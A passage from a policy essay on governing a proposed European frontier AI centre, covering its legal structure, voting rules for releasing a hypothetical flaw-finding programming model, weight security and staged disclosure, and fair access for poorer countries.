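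An EDIC must also stay open to every EU country on fair and reasonable terms, so EFAI would find it hard to turn away an EU government it considered a security risk. It would instead have to control access to particular projects, and perhaps require everyone who wants to join them to meet the same security standards.

The founders might copy features of another EDIC, for shared public software. It has an assembly of members, a director and an advisory board, according to NGI Commons' *DC*. CADE's *Commission launches digital commons EDIC to bolster Europe’s digital sovereignty* reports that its software will carry open-source licences by default and that it will have procedures for responding to security breaches. Open licences are a sensible default for office software, but EFAI would need an exception for dangerous models, which would be easier to agree on before any such model exists.

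CFG urged the founders of the earlier European Frontier AI Initiative (EFAI) to prepare security for sensitive research and to move away from decisions by consensus. It isn't publicly known whether EFAI will do either.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose ten governments jointly run a centre, and its new programming model finds serious flaws in widely used software that the best open models miss. Five governments want to publish the weights, because they paid for public research and small software projects need the help. The other five expect criminals and hostile states to use the model before most people have patched their systems.

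The centre has to secure the weights before anybody votes. The programme began in the lower tier because it looked like ordinary work on programming tools, so partner universities may already have copies. The centre can ask them to delete the files but can't be certain they all will. It would have been safer to keep the weights of every new model in one place until the centre had tested it.

The vote depends heavily on the rules. Suppose the five governments that favour publication contribute 60% of the money:

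- If each government has one vote, the result is a tie. CFG suggests a possible extra seat for the European Commission, whose representative would then decide.
- If votes follow contributions and a simple majority is enough, the centre publishes the model.
- If publication needs two-thirds of the weighted votes, the centre keeps the model private.
- If the centre publishes unless two-thirds vote against it, the model comes out.

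The same ten opinions can therefore lead to either result, and none of these rules depends on how dangerous the model is. An independent safety body would first assess that danger by comparing the model with open ones, and would find that publication would give attackers a substantial new ability. It would probably block the release and set a date for a review, perhaps in three months.

The model can still be useful in the meantime. The centre could report the flaws privately to the software's maintainers and let vetted maintainers use the model through a monitored service. Suppose the model finds 1,200 serious flaws and the maintainers can repair 100 a month. If the centre published the weights after three months, 900 flaws would still be unrepaired. After a year, the maintainers would have repaired them all.

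Even then, the model could find flaws in newer software. The centre should therefore wait until other open models can find most of the same flaws, or until defenders routinely check new software with equally good tools. It should hold back the training method for at least as long.

The rule on who may hold copies of the weights would matter more than the vote on whether to release a model, because a government that loses the vote may threaten to leave. If every member has a copy, that government can publish the model by itself, and the other members can do little except expel it, which is a weak deterrent to a country that is already leaving. If members have only had access through the centre's servers, the departing government keeps only what its scientists remember.

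### Restricted access and poorer countries

A model that the centre withholds from some people isn't a public good in the economist's sense. Poorer countries would probably lose most, because they are the least able to pay for membership or train a replacement. A small group of mostly rich countries would decide whom to trust, and CFG's possible criteria on democracy and the rule of law would exclude some poorer countries for reasons that have little to do with their computer security.

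This is a serious drawback, but a centre that restricts access can still produce public goods. When a maintainer repairs a flaw that the centre's model found, everyone who uses the program is safer, including people in countries that paid nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific advances, such as medical discoveries, which it could share with all its members at almost no extra cost once it had checked that they were safe. Sharing them with other countries would cost little more.

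A country with few chips may also get more use from a free hosted service than from a download. If EFAI reserved 2% of its planned 100 million GPU-hours a year for users in poorer countries, they would get 2 million hours, equivalent to about 230 chips running day and night. But a hosted service wouldn't help a farm adviser in a village without a signal, which is one reason to release low-risk models for download.

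The rules could limit the damage in other ways. The centre could publish every model unless the safety body showed that publication would add a serious danger, and non-member countries could have seats on that body. A restriction could end automatically once open models were as capable as the restricted one.

Users of a hosted service would still depend on the centre's members, who could withdraw access during a political dispute, as the United States did with Mythos and Fable. The centre could promise to cut off only users who misuse the service or fail to protect their accounts, and let an outside body hear appeals. Governments have broken such promises before, so a country that could afford it would be wise to keep an open model as a backup.
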